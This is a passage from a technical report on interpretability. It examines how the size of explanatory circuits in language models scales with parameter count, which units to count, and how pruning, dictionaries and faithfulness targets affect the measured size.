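Each edge takes more bits to locate in a larger model, but the circuit as a whole takes fewer bits to describe if the edge count falls by more than about a fifth as total parameters grow 64-fold, from 7.4 million to 475.1 million. If the count fell by half, from 1,000 edges to 500, the bits needed to locate them would fall from 22,800 to 14,400. Over this range, the increase in bits per edge adds only about 0.06 to the exponent, so it would cancel a slight decline in edges but not a steep one. A full description must also give each weight's value, but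 the bits needed for each value don't depend on the size of the model.

If the number of nonzero weights is fixed, a list of all their locations gets longer as the model gets wider, because each weight has more possible locations. For 3.7 million nonzero weights, the list grows from about 92 million bits at 29.7 million total parameters to 107 million bits at 475.1 million. The explanation of each task could therefore shrink while the description of the whole network grows slightly.

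It is also uncertain how much of this applies to dense models. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly. The correlation between their losses is 0.93, about the same as the 0.94 between two dense models trained from different random starting points. But models can make similar errors with very different circuits.

The bracket task provides better evidence. The sparse model's circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Both the full sparse model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake. This suggests that sparse and dense models share a mechanism for this task, but not that the circuit would change with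 size in the same way in dense models.

### A replication that questions the circuits

All of these sizes depend on the pruning, which requires only that the circuit have a low loss on the task. A circuit can achieve that without working in the same way as the full model. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori, then a fellow at Anthropic, repeated the main comparison and looked for signs of this problem.

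Drori trained sparse and dense models on short stories and measured circuits for three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name;
- a simplified version of IOI, in which the model chooses "him" or "her";
- deciding whether a sentence ends with a full stop or a question mark.

The main result mostly held up. For the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. For the question mark task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, so the advantage of sparse models is not just a result of counting edges. However, this comparison of sparse and dense models did not test whether circuits shrink as sparse models get wider.

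Drori then pruned a model on a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of the answers right. The real pronoun task needed fewer nodes, about 10, for a similar loss, but the nonsense result shows that a small circuit with a low loss does not prove that the model contains the mechanism.

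Even on real tasks, the circuits sometimes worked differently from the model. In the full model, one attention head found the name by attending to it strongly. The pruned circuit had lost the parts that direct the head's attention, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining channels were active almost only on names. Someone who studied only this circuit would miss an important step in the model's computation.

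Pruning could also change the meaning of individual nodes. One node in an IOI circuit activated positively on male names in the full model but negatively on female names in the pruned model. Another appeared to classify sentences as questions in the pruned model but did not in the full model.

The fourth test was whether the circuits behave like the model on new prompts. In Drori's version of IOI, the pronoun must match the gender of the first of two names, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". Drori pruned the model only on prompts with one male and one female name. On those prompts, a circuit can succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender from the second name. Choosing the opposite gender from the second name fails when both names have the same gender.

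The full model was right on 81% of the same-gender prompts, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times from different random starting points. In 77 runs the circuit reached the target loss, but many of these circuits gave the correct answer a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

### How much of the size comes from the pruning

Most of Drori's experiments used zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation. Pronoun matching took about 10 nodes with zero ablation and about 100 with mean ablation. This tenfold difference on one task is larger than the eightfold range marked on Gao and colleagues' plot of circuit sizes, although their plot counts edges, not nodes. Drori wrote in hindsight that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, so the nonsense circuit raises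 a concern about their method but doesn't test it directly.

Layer normalisation can also make circuits look smaller than they should. It divides the residual stream by its overall size, which shrinks when most of the nodes are removed. The last normalisation then scales up whatever remains, so a few nodes that contribute little to the right answer can have a large effect. When Drori fixed the scaling at the values from the full model, the circuits became much larger at the same loss. This did not reliably make them more faithful, because generalisation to same-gender prompts improved in a wider model but got worse in a narrower one.

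Gao and colleagues use a similar normalisation in their models. After pruning, they also adjusted the scale and offset of the circuit's output, but acknowledged it was unclear whether this was justified in general. Both steps could help a weak circuit reach the target.

Gao and colleagues expected some criticism of their ablations. They argued that putting a model into an unnatural state should damage its performance far more often than help it, so mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look too small. This is reasonable for an ablation chosen at random, but pruning searches for the ablations that give the best result. A researcher working on parameter decomposition, another way of breaking networks into parts, made this point in a comment on Drori's post. In a large network, a search can select nodes whose removal has effects that cancel out to give the right answer.

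The commenter proposed ablating random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets that an adversary chooses to do the most damage. The circuit would then have to work regardless of which other nodes were present. An unrestricted adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so the commenter's group makes it choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts.

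Gao and colleagues had already considered a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which applies resampling ablation to every supposedly irrelevant node. They found it much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They also deleted the circuits' nodes and left the rest of the network intact. Performance on the tasks collapsed, so the circuits contain parts that the models need, even if they leave out others.

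Drori concluded that the pruning is flawed and that the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), supports this distinction by assessing sparse models without extracting circuits. It examines single weights in Gao and colleagues' coding model, in a sparse and a dense model from Drori's work, and in Pythia-70m. A language model writes a short account of when a given weight matters, and the researchers test that account on new text. According to its conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, 17–35% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models were interpretable, compared with 5–9% in the dense models.

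This defence of sparse training does not extend to the measured effect of width, because all the circuit sizes in that result were found by pruning. A wider model gives the search more nodes to choose from, and so more chances of finding a small set that happens to reach the target. Circuits could then appear to shrink with width even if the model's real mechanism stayed the same size. But a larger search is also harder to complete, which would make circuits in wider models look too big. Running Drori's nonsense task on each width, with Gao and colleagues' pruning settings, would help separate these possibilities. If the nonsense circuits shrank as fast as the real ones, the fall in circuit size would be largely a product of the search.

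## Choosing what to count

Gao and colleagues counted edges between much smaller units than Makou and colleagues did. A difference like this can determine the scaling exponent before anyone measures a model. For example, a layer might perform a very simple operation, detecting one direction in the residual stream (a fixed pattern across its channels) and writing another direction back. If we widen the model by adding channels to the stream, while keeping the same depth and number of heads, the parameter count N grows roughly as the square of the width d, but the operation stays just as simple.

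| What one counts | Size at width d | b if only the width grows |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that perform the operation | 1 | 0 |
| Features, if the dictionary is free | 2 | 0 |
| Numbers needed to write down the two directions | 2d | 0.5 |
| Weights that the operation uses | d² | 1 |

The operation uses a matrix of d² weights, but the two directions, with d numbers each, are enough to reconstruct that matrix. Measured in heads, the explanation doesn't grow, but measured in weights it grows as fast as the model, even though both descriptions of the operation are correct.

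### Heads, blocks and their edges

When heads and MLP blocks are the nodes, the size of a Pythia model's graph follows from its architecture. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP block of a layer all read the same residual stream at the same moment, so no edges run within a layer. Let L be the number of layers, h the number of heads in each, and c = h + 1 the number of nodes per layer. The graph also has an input node for the token vectors and an output node for the logits. Its edges are:

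- one edge straight from the input to the output;
- cL edges from the input to the nodes, and another cL from the nodes to the output;
- c² edges for each pair of layers, because every node in the later layer can read from every node in the earlier one. There are L(L − 1)/2 such pairs.

Together that makes

E = 1 + 2cL + c²L(L − 1)/2

Pythia-70m has 6 layers of 8 heads, so c = 9 and E = 1 + 108 + 1,215 = 1,324. Pythia-410m has 24 layers of 16 heads, so c = 17 and E = 1 + 816 + 79,764 = 80,581. The formula reproduces all five graph sizes that Makou and colleagues report, including these two.

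The width d doesn't appear in the formula, so the wider Pythia-1.4b has the same graph as Pythia-410m. Each of its nodes contains four times as many weights. An MLP block, for example, grows from about 8.4 million weights to 33.6 million but still counts as one node. The edge count would stay the same even if the larger block took several more steps to do its part of a task.

The formula's edge count can rise without any increase in parameters. If Pythia-1b had 16 heads per layer instead of 8, each half as wide, it would have the same number of parameters, but its graph would go from 10,009 edges to 35,225. Counting conventions matter about as much. Pythia-160m and GPT-2 Small both have 12 layers of 12 heads, yet the usual figures are 11,467 edges for Pythia-160m and 32,491 for GPT-2 Small, mainly because only the GPT-2 figure counts query, key and value inputs separately.

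Heads may not be the natural parts of attention. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a small model's weights into simpler pieces and found that the pieces in the attention layers typically span several heads. A larger model could spread one such piece over more heads, which would raise the number of heads in the explanation without adding a new mechanism.

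A study that counts a circuit's edges also needs to test the circuit with only those edges. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any node that has at least one edge in the circuit, so they test a bigger circuit than the one they report. Makou and colleagues found that this inflates a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

"Smallest" is ambiguous too, whatever the unit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines four grades of minimal circuit. In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single part breaks faithfulness. A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest parts of any faithful circuit, and its size is what this report means by explanation size. In the paper's toy example, removing any one node from a three-node circuit breaks faithfulness, but removing two together leaves a faithful circuit of one node. Removing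 parts one at a time would therefore give a size of 3 when the correct answer is 1.

Head-level edges are still worth counting, because finding them takes little compute and most earlier results use them. They suit questions about routing, such as whether more components pass information to each other in a larger model. Experiments should report both the absolute count and E, since the share and the count moved in opposite directions in Makou and colleagues' circuits.

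### Neurons and single weights

Counting neurons makes the measure sensitive to width. Pythia-410m has 98,304 MLP neurons and Pythia-1.4b has 196,608, so an experimenter can see when a computation spreads across more neurons within a block that is a single node in the coarser graph.

The drawback is that more candidates give a search more chances to succeed by luck, the same problem that Drori's nonsense circuits raised for wider sparse models. Doubling the number of neurons multiplies the number of possible ten-neuron sets by about a thousand.

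A second difficulty is that there is no particular reason to expect a dense model's computations to line up with single channels. Rotating the residual stream would make every channel a mixture of the old ones. If the weights that read and write it were adjusted to compensate, the model would give the same outputs, apart from details of normalisation, but the number of channels in a circuit could change completely. MLP neurons are less arbitrary because each applies its own nonlinear function, though superposition affects them too.

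Counting weights works best in models like those of Gao and colleagues, where most weights are zero and each remaining connection is meaningful. In a dense model, MLP neurons are the better fine-grained unit. Even the simple operation described above uses all d² weights of a matrix, so a weight count would probably grow with width even if the mechanism became no more complicated.

### Features and the cost of the dictionary

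*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, allows both components and features as nodes. Ten heads and ten features are very different amounts of explanation, because heads already exist in the model, while the researcher has to learn and supply the features.

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Circuits made of these features can look small. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* places SAEs at only four points in the model, roughly ten layers apart, and optimises an on/off mask over their features. One circuit reaches 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features, in a model about 70 times the size of GPT-2 Small.

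The count of 20 features leaves out the dictionaries they were selected from. Suppose a dictionary for GPT-2 Small has 12,288 features, each a direction in the model's 768-dimensional residual stream. Writing them down takes 12,288 × 768 = 9.4 million numbers for one layer, and 113 million for all 12 layers. The model has 124 million parameters, so the dictionaries are about as large as the model they are used to explain. Including the encoders, which detect the features, would double the 113 million.

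On a model ladder, the experimenter's choice of dictionary size can determine the exponent b. A transformer layer of standard proportions has about 12d² weights, and a dictionary of D features has dD numbers, so the dictionary is D/(12d) times as large as its layer. This ratio is 1.33 in the GPT-2 example. If the experimenter trains 16 features per channel at every model size, the ratio stays at 1.33 and b is 1 relative to the layers' parameters, whatever the models are like. With 12,288 features at every size, the ratio halves each time the width doubles, and b is 0.5 if only the width grows.

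So dictionaries should be matched across model sizes by how well they reconstruct the activations, rather than by their number of features. Reconstruction quality can be measured as the increase in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and this increase should be the same at every size. A dictionary with a fixed number of features would probably reconstruct a larger model's activations less well. Many researchers correct for poor reconstruction by adding an error node, which carries everything the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that a worse SAE pushes more information into this node, so fewer features are needed to reach a given faithfulness. Circuits could therefore appear to shrink with scale only because the dictionaries were getting worse. The Gemma circuits have no error nodes, and a ladder experiment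 should leave them out too.

The number of SAEs also affects the count. An SAE on the residual stream must represent everything that later layers will use, including information that earlier layers computed and the current layer leaves unchanged. In the Gemma study's IOI circuits, each name needs a feature in every SAE, so the counts are high even though the model may do nothing to the name between one SAE and the next. With one SAE per layer, the same name would be counted about twice as often in a model twice as deep. Placing the same number of SAEs at the same relative depths in every model avoids this, but doesn't show how or when the model computes a feature.

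Two results that Bushnaq and colleagues compare suggest that the D needed to hold quality constant can be very large. With a 16-million-feature SAE on a single layer, GPT-4 performed only as well as it had after 10% of its training. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's width, but at the width of the older GPT-3, about 12,000 channels, the SAE's decoder would hold some 190 billion numbers, more than GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues' own method did about as well on all the layers of a 67-million-parameter model, with roughly 10,000 live pieces. The two cases differ in model, method and how much of the model they replace, so they give no exponent for how D must grow with model size. To get one, an experimenter would train dictionaries of several sizes on each model in a series of increasing size and find the D at which each model reaches the common standard.

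### Bits as a common unit

Description length puts all these units on one scale by asking how many bits it takes to write the explanation down. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this to SAEs. They imagine sending a layer's activations to someone who has the dictionary. If L₀ features are active for a token, out of D, the message takes at most about

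L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

where B is the number of bits for each feature's strength and log₂ D is the number needed to say which feature it is. Their example is an open SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on average. With B = 7, each token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 activations at the same precision takes 5,376. The SAE's version is not quite as good, because it captures only 93% of the variance.

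The formula penalises a dictionary that is too large. In the extreme case, the dictionary has a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one is ever active. Counting active features would rank this as the best possible explanation, even though it is only a lookup table. The paper reports 13,993 bits per token for this dictionary, while the formula gives about 2,006, but both figures are higher than 1,405.

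Description length also gives a rule for when to split a feature in two. Suppose features A and B are each present 10% of the time. A dictionary can list them separately, or use three features for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average. But if A and B are independent, it takes 0.95 bits per token, compared with 0.94 for the two-feature version, so splitting isn't worthwhile. If they occur together 8% of the time, the three-feature version takes 0.69 bits, compared with 0.94, so "both" should be a separate feature. Larger dictionaries tend to split features more finely, so the number of features in a circuit is hard to compare between dictionaries of different sizes.

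Ayonrinde and colleagues do not count the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself, because that number stays the same however much data one describes. This is reasonable for a large corpus. In the GPT-2 example, the decoder has 19.2 million numbers, which take 154 million bits at 8 bits each. The dictionary saves 3,971 bits per token, so the savings exceed the decoder's size after about 39,000 tokens. But an IOI experiment might use 500 prompts of 15 tokens each, and on so little text the dictionary takes about five times as many bits as it saves. The dictionary's size also varies along a model ladder.

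The method has had little testing. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities on images of handwritten digits, keeping reconstruction error the same. The SAE with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes, while other settings gave isolated points or nearly complete digits. The GPT-2 figures are only a calculation about an existing SAE.

### The bits in a single circuit

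A circuit's description has to specify which edges the circuit contains, what its parts do numerically and what they mean. The length of the first item is easy to calculate, because specifying k edges out of E takes about log₂ C(E, k) bits, where C(E, k) is the number of ways to choose them. The table applies this formula to Makou and colleagues' copying circuits.

| Model | Edges in the circuit | Bits to name them | Bits per edge |
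|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 436 | 1,210 | 2.8 |
| Pythia-160m | 1,399 | 6,140 | 4.4 |
| Pythia-410m | 3,465 | 20,600 | 6.0 |
| Pythia-1b | 941 | 4,500 | 4.8 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2,095 | 14,000 | 6.7 |

Each edge takes more bits to specify in a larger graph, so the exponent rises from 0.35 for the edge count to 0.58 for the bits. Both estimates are too uncertain to rule out zero, but the gap between them comes entirely from the change of unit. This gap is much larger than the 0.06 for locating single weights in Gao and colleagues' models, because the Pythia circuits contain a large share of the edges in the small graphs and a tiny share in the large ones.

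The list of edges is a negligible part of the full description. For Pythia-1.4b, the list takes less than two kilobytes, while the 33.6 million weights in just one of its MLP blocks take about 33.6 megabytes at 8 bits each. A head-level circuit diagram therefore omits nearly all of the information needed to run the circuit, and the amount it omits grows with width. The diagram is enough to support a claim about the outline of a computation, but not a claim about how much there is to explain.

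Meaning is the hardest part of an explanation to measure in bits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which studies small networks trained to act as logic gates, notes that the number of possible interpretations of a circuit grows exponentially with the circuit's size. The number of bits needed to specify one interpretation is the logarithm of that number, so it grows in proportion to the circuit's size. If each part can have one of 1,000 roles, labeling it adds about 10 bits. Labels would then increase the constant a without changing b, as long as larger models don't need a much larger set of roles.

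*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes that interpretability methods should minimise description length, with faithfulness and complexity as measurable stand-ins. It also notes that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing capacity, which is a poor model of a human because a short description can take a very long time to unpack.

### Splitting up the weights

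Parameter decomposition applies the idea of a short description to the weights themselves. Researchers write the network as a sum of simpler networks and aim for each input to need only a few of them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the first two versions. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) learns components that each cover the whole network and keeps the ones with the most influence on an example. Each component takes as much memory as the model, so the method uses a lot of memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) uses much smaller subcomponents, each a single matrix built from one input direction and one output direction, like the simple operation at the start of this section. SPD also trains a second network to predict which subcomponents an input needs.

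APD has worked on toy models, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that SPD had got as far as one layer of GPT-2 Small before their paper. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is the first of the family to cover a full language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents in 24 weight matrices. Training left 9,972 alive, and the model uses an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%, at each token position.

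These figures separate the size of an explanation of one prediction from the size of an explanation of the whole model, which other methods conflate. Each subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers to write down in this model's attention matrices and 3,840 in its MLP matrices. The 205 subcomponents used at one position therefore contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or 1–3% of the roughly 28 million weights in the layers. The complete set of 9,972 contains between 15 and 38 million, so an explanation of the whole model is about as long as the model itself.

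The account is also not very accurate at that size. With only the subcomponents in use switched on, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level it had reached after 12% of its training. The count depends heavily on how strictly a circuit is tested. For the word "her" in "The princess lost her crown", Bushnaq and colleagues found one circuit of 6 subcomponents and another of 150 in the same model, using the same units. The larger circuit had to withstand a search for damaging ablations.

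The comparison of VPD with transcoders, which imitate an MLP block using sparse features, used three measures of size: active units per matrix, active units per MLP block, and total parameters in the active units. VPD did better on all three, but its lead disappeared when all the methods were trained on matching objectives. The result therefore depended on the training objective rather than on which measure was used.

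Counting only active units would be easy to exploit. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with a separate component for every training example that gives the right output for that example. Every prediction then has an explanation of size one, but the explanations teach us nothing about the network. They rule this out by requiring that unused components can be removed in any combination without harm. Counting the full set of components would also expose the problem, because there would be as many components as training examples.

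The VPD paper considers what should have a short description. VPD shortens the list of parameters that a prediction uses, and the paper calls this a stand-in for a short description of the computation. Its circuit diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given prompt, but one can't run a diagram to get the output. The number of nodes in a diagram is therefore a lower limit on what a complete explanation would contain. The paper describes finding a general measure of a subcomponent's simplicity as an open problem.

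### The cost of checking an explanation

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) measures explanations by the work it takes to verify them. The goal is to prove that a model's accuracy on a task is at least some figure. The proof is a computation that bounds the worst possible error, and its length is the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Running the model on every possible input proves its exact accuracy but takes a huge amount of work. Running it on only some of the inputs takes less work but proves a looser bound. A researcher who understands the mechanism should be able to prove a tighter bound than this with the same amount of work.

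Using proofs to measure explanation size has two advantages for a scaling experiment. A proof can't leave out the parts of the model that are hard to explain, and the exponent is known for a baseline proof that uses no understanding of the model. Such a proof runs the model on a fixed list of inputs, which takes work roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so b = 1. A lower exponent would be evidence of real compression.

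Worst-case bounds get looser as they are combined, however. In one of the paper's examples, a quantity has an exact value of about 1.8. A bound that ignores most of the structure gives 2.0, while one that uses the structure step by step gives 97. The resources needed for the proofs can also grow exponentially with the number of layers. The paper lists this as an open problem, with induction heads in a toy model as the test case. At present, a ladder with models of different depths would mostly measure the weakness of the proof technique, so proof length is usable only for toy models with a fixed number of layers.

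### Compressed weights as a ceiling

A network's weights already describe it faithfully, and one can shorten that description by storing them as coarsely as performance allows. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) measured how coarse the weights could be in Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, a far wider range than any method above has covered. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5.

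The paper compares the results with the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how quickly a model's loss rises as its weights move away from their trained values. In its theory, each weight needs about (λ/N) × log₂(1/ε) bits, where ε is the permitted increase in loss. All N weights together need λ × log₂(1/ε) bits, so for a fixed ε the length of the description is proportional to λ. In an idealised model without redundancy, λ is N/2 and b is 1. Neural networks have redundant weights, which makes λ smaller. Over long stretches of each model's training, the number of values needed rises linearly with the estimate of λ. This supports the theory only loosely, because the theory is about bits, which are the logarithm of that number. The estimates of λ are also sensitive to their settings and may be biased.

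The compressed size is an upper limit on the length of a model's shortest description, and an explanation longer than that hasn't compressed anything. It doesn't limit the length of the shortest explanation a person could follow, which might have to be much longer. The limit also isn't very strict, because the loss of 0.5 is more than twice the rise that took Bushnaq and colleagues' model back to 12% of its training, though the two figures come from different models.

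Rounding alone also can't produce a low exponent. From 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of weights grows about 490-fold. Even if the bits per weight fell from 6 to 2, b would only drop to 0.82. A lower ceiling would require methods that remove weights. Urdshals and colleagues tried removing attention heads at random and approximating matrices by simpler ones. The pruning curves were too rugged to compare with λ, and the second method could hardly reduce the total for the smaller models because the embeddings contain most of their parameters.

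### A primary measure and what to report beside it

For a single behaviour, the best primary measure is the description length, in bits, of everything the circuit needs to run. The description includes the names of the circuit's units and connections and the numbers inside them, written at the same stated precision for every model. An experimenter can't lower this total by hiding complexity inside a larger node or a longer dictionary, as they can with every simple count. Rank-one subcomponents and MLP neurons are the most practical units. For features, the total should include the directions the circuit uses and the weights that connect them, but not the entire dictionary, which serves many other behaviours. At a width of 3,584, the 20 features of the Gemma circuit take about 72,000 numbers, not counting the weights that compute one feature from another.

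The numbers inside the units will account for most of the explanation's size. The 150 subcomponents for "her" contain at least 230,000 numbers, or 1.8 million bits at 8 bits each, while naming them takes around 2,000 bits. Every direction has more numbers in a wider model, so for a circuit with the same parts, the exponent b will be 0.5 if only the width grows, or about a third if depth grows in step with it. The result to look for is a departure from whichever of these values applies, and b = 0 would mean that larger models use fewer parts.

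For this reason, every table should report the number of units alongside the bits. The number of units is also a better guide to a reader's workload, since people will read each unit's label rather than its thousands of numbers. If the bits grow but the number of units doesn't, the units have become larger, and labelling them may take no more work. Growth in the number of units is a bigger problem, because each additional unit needs an interpretation.

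Three other figures take little extra work to report. Head-level edge counts, given with the size of the graph, allow comparison with earlier studies. Readers can use the size of each feature dictionary and the loss it causes to check that the dictionaries were equally good. For claims about whole models, the total should include the complete dictionary or set of subcomponents, and should be compared with the compressed size of the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition would not clearly be smaller than the compressed weights, because its live subcomponents may contain more numbers than the weights in the layers.

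## Fixing how faithful the explanation must be

Even with the unit settled, a circuit's size depends on how closely the circuit must match the model. Changing that standard can change which of two models has the larger circuit.

### Two models and five targets

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Adam Elimadi further trained two copies of GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens in the same order. One copy was trained normally. For the other, half of the training signal came from inputs whose token vectors an attack had shifted slightly to raise the model's loss. Both copies remained highly accurate on IOI, at 99.6% and 99.4%.

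Elimadi ranked the edges with EAP-IG, kept the top ones, and gave every other edge the value it has when the names in the prompt are swapped. The table shows how many edges were needed to reach each faithfulness target.

| Training | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model has the smaller circuit at the 70% target, but at 95% its circuit is eight times as large as the other model's. Between those two targets, the ordinary model's circuit grows about 31-fold, while the other model's doubles.

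This experiment compares training methods using two models of the same size. But suppose the adversarially trained model had ten times as many parameters as the other. The scaling exponent b would then be 0.29 at a target of 70%, zero at 80% and 85%, −0.60 at 90% and −0.90 at 95%. A researcher who used only one target could report growth, no change or a steep decline, depending on the target.

The edge counts come from a coarse grid whose steps roughly double the number of edges. A count of 512 means the true figure is between 256 and 512, and a count of 16,000 means it is between 8,000 and 16,000. The ordinary model's growth is therefore between about 16-fold and 62-fold. The gap at 95% is too wide for the grid to explain, but the tied counts at 80% and 85% could actually differ by almost a factor of two.

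The ordinary model's faithfulness is 0.87 with 1,000 edges and only 0.91 with 8,000, so a small change in the target within this range greatly changes the number of edges needed. Lowering the target from 0.90 to 0.88 would halve that number, from 4,000 to 2,000. The range of edge counts is even wider for the same model on the greater-than task, where 128 edges give a faithfulness of 0.88 but reaching 0.95 takes 8,000.

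The adversarially trained model's faithfulness on IOI also dips as edges are added, from 0.97 with 2,000 edges to 0.92 with 4,000, before rising to 0.98 with 8,000. If a circuit had to reach 95% faithfulness and stay at or above it as more edges were added, this model would need 8,000 edges, and the eightfold gap would shrink to twofold.

The adversarially trained models needed fewer edges at 90% and 95% in all six training settings that Elimadi tried, and in a second pair of models trained on different web text. The reversal at 70% is less certain, because in the second pair the adversarially trained model had the smaller circuit at 70% too, with 512 edges against 1,000. Elimadi searched for each circuit only once, on 200 prompts, and does not consider a circuit faithful below 85%.

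### Relative and absolute targets

These targets are relative, because they require a percentage of each model's own performance. An absolute target requires the same score from every model. Suppose two full models have logit differences of 2 and 4 on a task, and both score zero with everything ablated. A relative target of 80% requires a score of 1.6 from the weaker model's circuit and 3.2 from the stronger one's. An absolute target of 1.6 requires only 40% of the stronger model's performance.

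If the stronger model is also the larger one, the absolute target gives a lower exponent than the relative target. Suppose the larger model has ten times the parameters, and each edge adds 0.01 to the score in both models. Under the relative target, the circuits have 160 and 320 edges, so the exponent b is 0.30. Under the absolute target, both have 160 edges, so b = 0. If each edge in the larger model added 0.02 instead, the relative target would give b = 0 and the absolute target b = −0.30.

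A third option is to limit how far a circuit's score may fall below the full model's. If the permitted shortfall is 0.4, the circuits for models scoring 2.0 and 4.0 must score at least 1.6 and 3.6, or 80% and 90% of the full models' scores. Of the three options, this is the strictest for the stronger model. A limit on KL divergence works similarly, because it restricts how far the circuit's predictions may be from the model's.

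An absolute target suits the question of how large a circuit a model needs for a given level of competence. Gao and colleagues used one when they pruned every circuit to a loss of 0.15. But an absolute target leaves unexplained whatever the larger model does better, which someone auditing that model would want to understand. A relative target covers the improvement, though some of it may only be greater confidence, since the logit difference can keep rising after a model gets every prompt right. The best way to avoid both problems is to choose behaviours on which all the models score about the same, because the two kinds of target then nearly coincide. Elimadi did not treat greater-than as a test of the main claim because the adversarially trained model scored 0.44 on it and the ordinary one 0.67.

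Relative targets also depend on which score counts as zero faithfulness. Elimadi used the score on corrupted prompts, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the score with every node mean-ablated. The hypothetical IOI circuit used earlier to explain faithfulness scored 2.3, compared with 3.5 for the full model, and had a faithfulness of 0.8 by Elimadi's definition. If the fully ablated model scored 0, the circuit's faithfulness would be only 0.66 by the 2026 paper's definition.

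### Reporting the whole curve

No single faithfulness target suits every purpose, so an experimenter should report the size at several targets and fit b separately at each. If b is similar at all of them, the choice of target hardly matters. If b rises with the target, the core of the computation stays compact in larger models while the finer details spread over more parts.

Compressing the curve into one number loses this information. Elimadi also calculated the area under each model's faithfulness curve, which was 0.87 for the ordinary model and 0.60 for the other. The ordinary model does better by that measure, even though it needs far more edges at high faithfulness targets.

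A finer grid takes little extra compute when the search produces a ranked list of edges, because each extra point only requires testing one more circuit. On a grid where each size is double the last, the measured size can be almost twice the true figure. If that happens at only one end of a series of models spanning a factor of 100 in parameters, b is off by up to 0.15. Repeatedly halving the remaining interval on a logarithmic scale reduces the error in size to about 2% after five tests, provided the curve crosses the target only once.

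### Which output to compare

The logit difference compares only two words. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 80% and "John" 4%, and a circuit gives them 20% and 1%. "Mary" is 20 times as likely as "John" in both, so the logit differences are identical and the circuit appears perfectly faithful by this measure. Yet the circuit gives other words a total probability of 79%, compared with 16% in the model. The task loss, which depends on the probability of the right answer, "Mary", rises from 0.22 to 1.61, and the KL divergence is at least 0.91.

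KL divergence would detect this failure, but it also counts differences unrelated to the task. If the model gives "the" a probability of 5% after the IOI prompt, the circuit has to reproduce that. Larger models may make more refined predictions about such words, which would make the IOI circuit grow for reasons unrelated to IOI. A fixed threshold for each edge does not keep KL constant either, since KL drifted along the Pythia series.

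Task loss lies between the two. It rises when a circuit stops predicting names, but doesn't depend on how the circuit divides the remaining probability among wrong answers. For a single behaviour with a clear wrong answer, the logit difference is the best primary metric because it isolates the behaviour, as long as the experimenter also reports the other two for the same circuits. A whole model has no single wrong answer to compare with, so the metric has to be the loss or KL divergence on ordinary text.

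### What replaces the missing parts

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined the original IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small and showed that faithfulness scores depend on details of the measurement procedure. It compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The IOI circuit originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, but when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of whole nodes, the median rose well above 100%. Resampling ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at positions outside the circuit. The number of prompts used to calculate the mean also affected the score.

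Some of this variation arises because different ablations define different tasks. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resampling that edge changes nothing, so the correct circuit for that ablation can leave it out, but zero ablation destroys the information, so the correct circuit must include it. Similarly, in IOI, a circuit tested with zero ablation must include the decision to output a name at all, while one tested with mean ablation over similar prompts doesn't need to.

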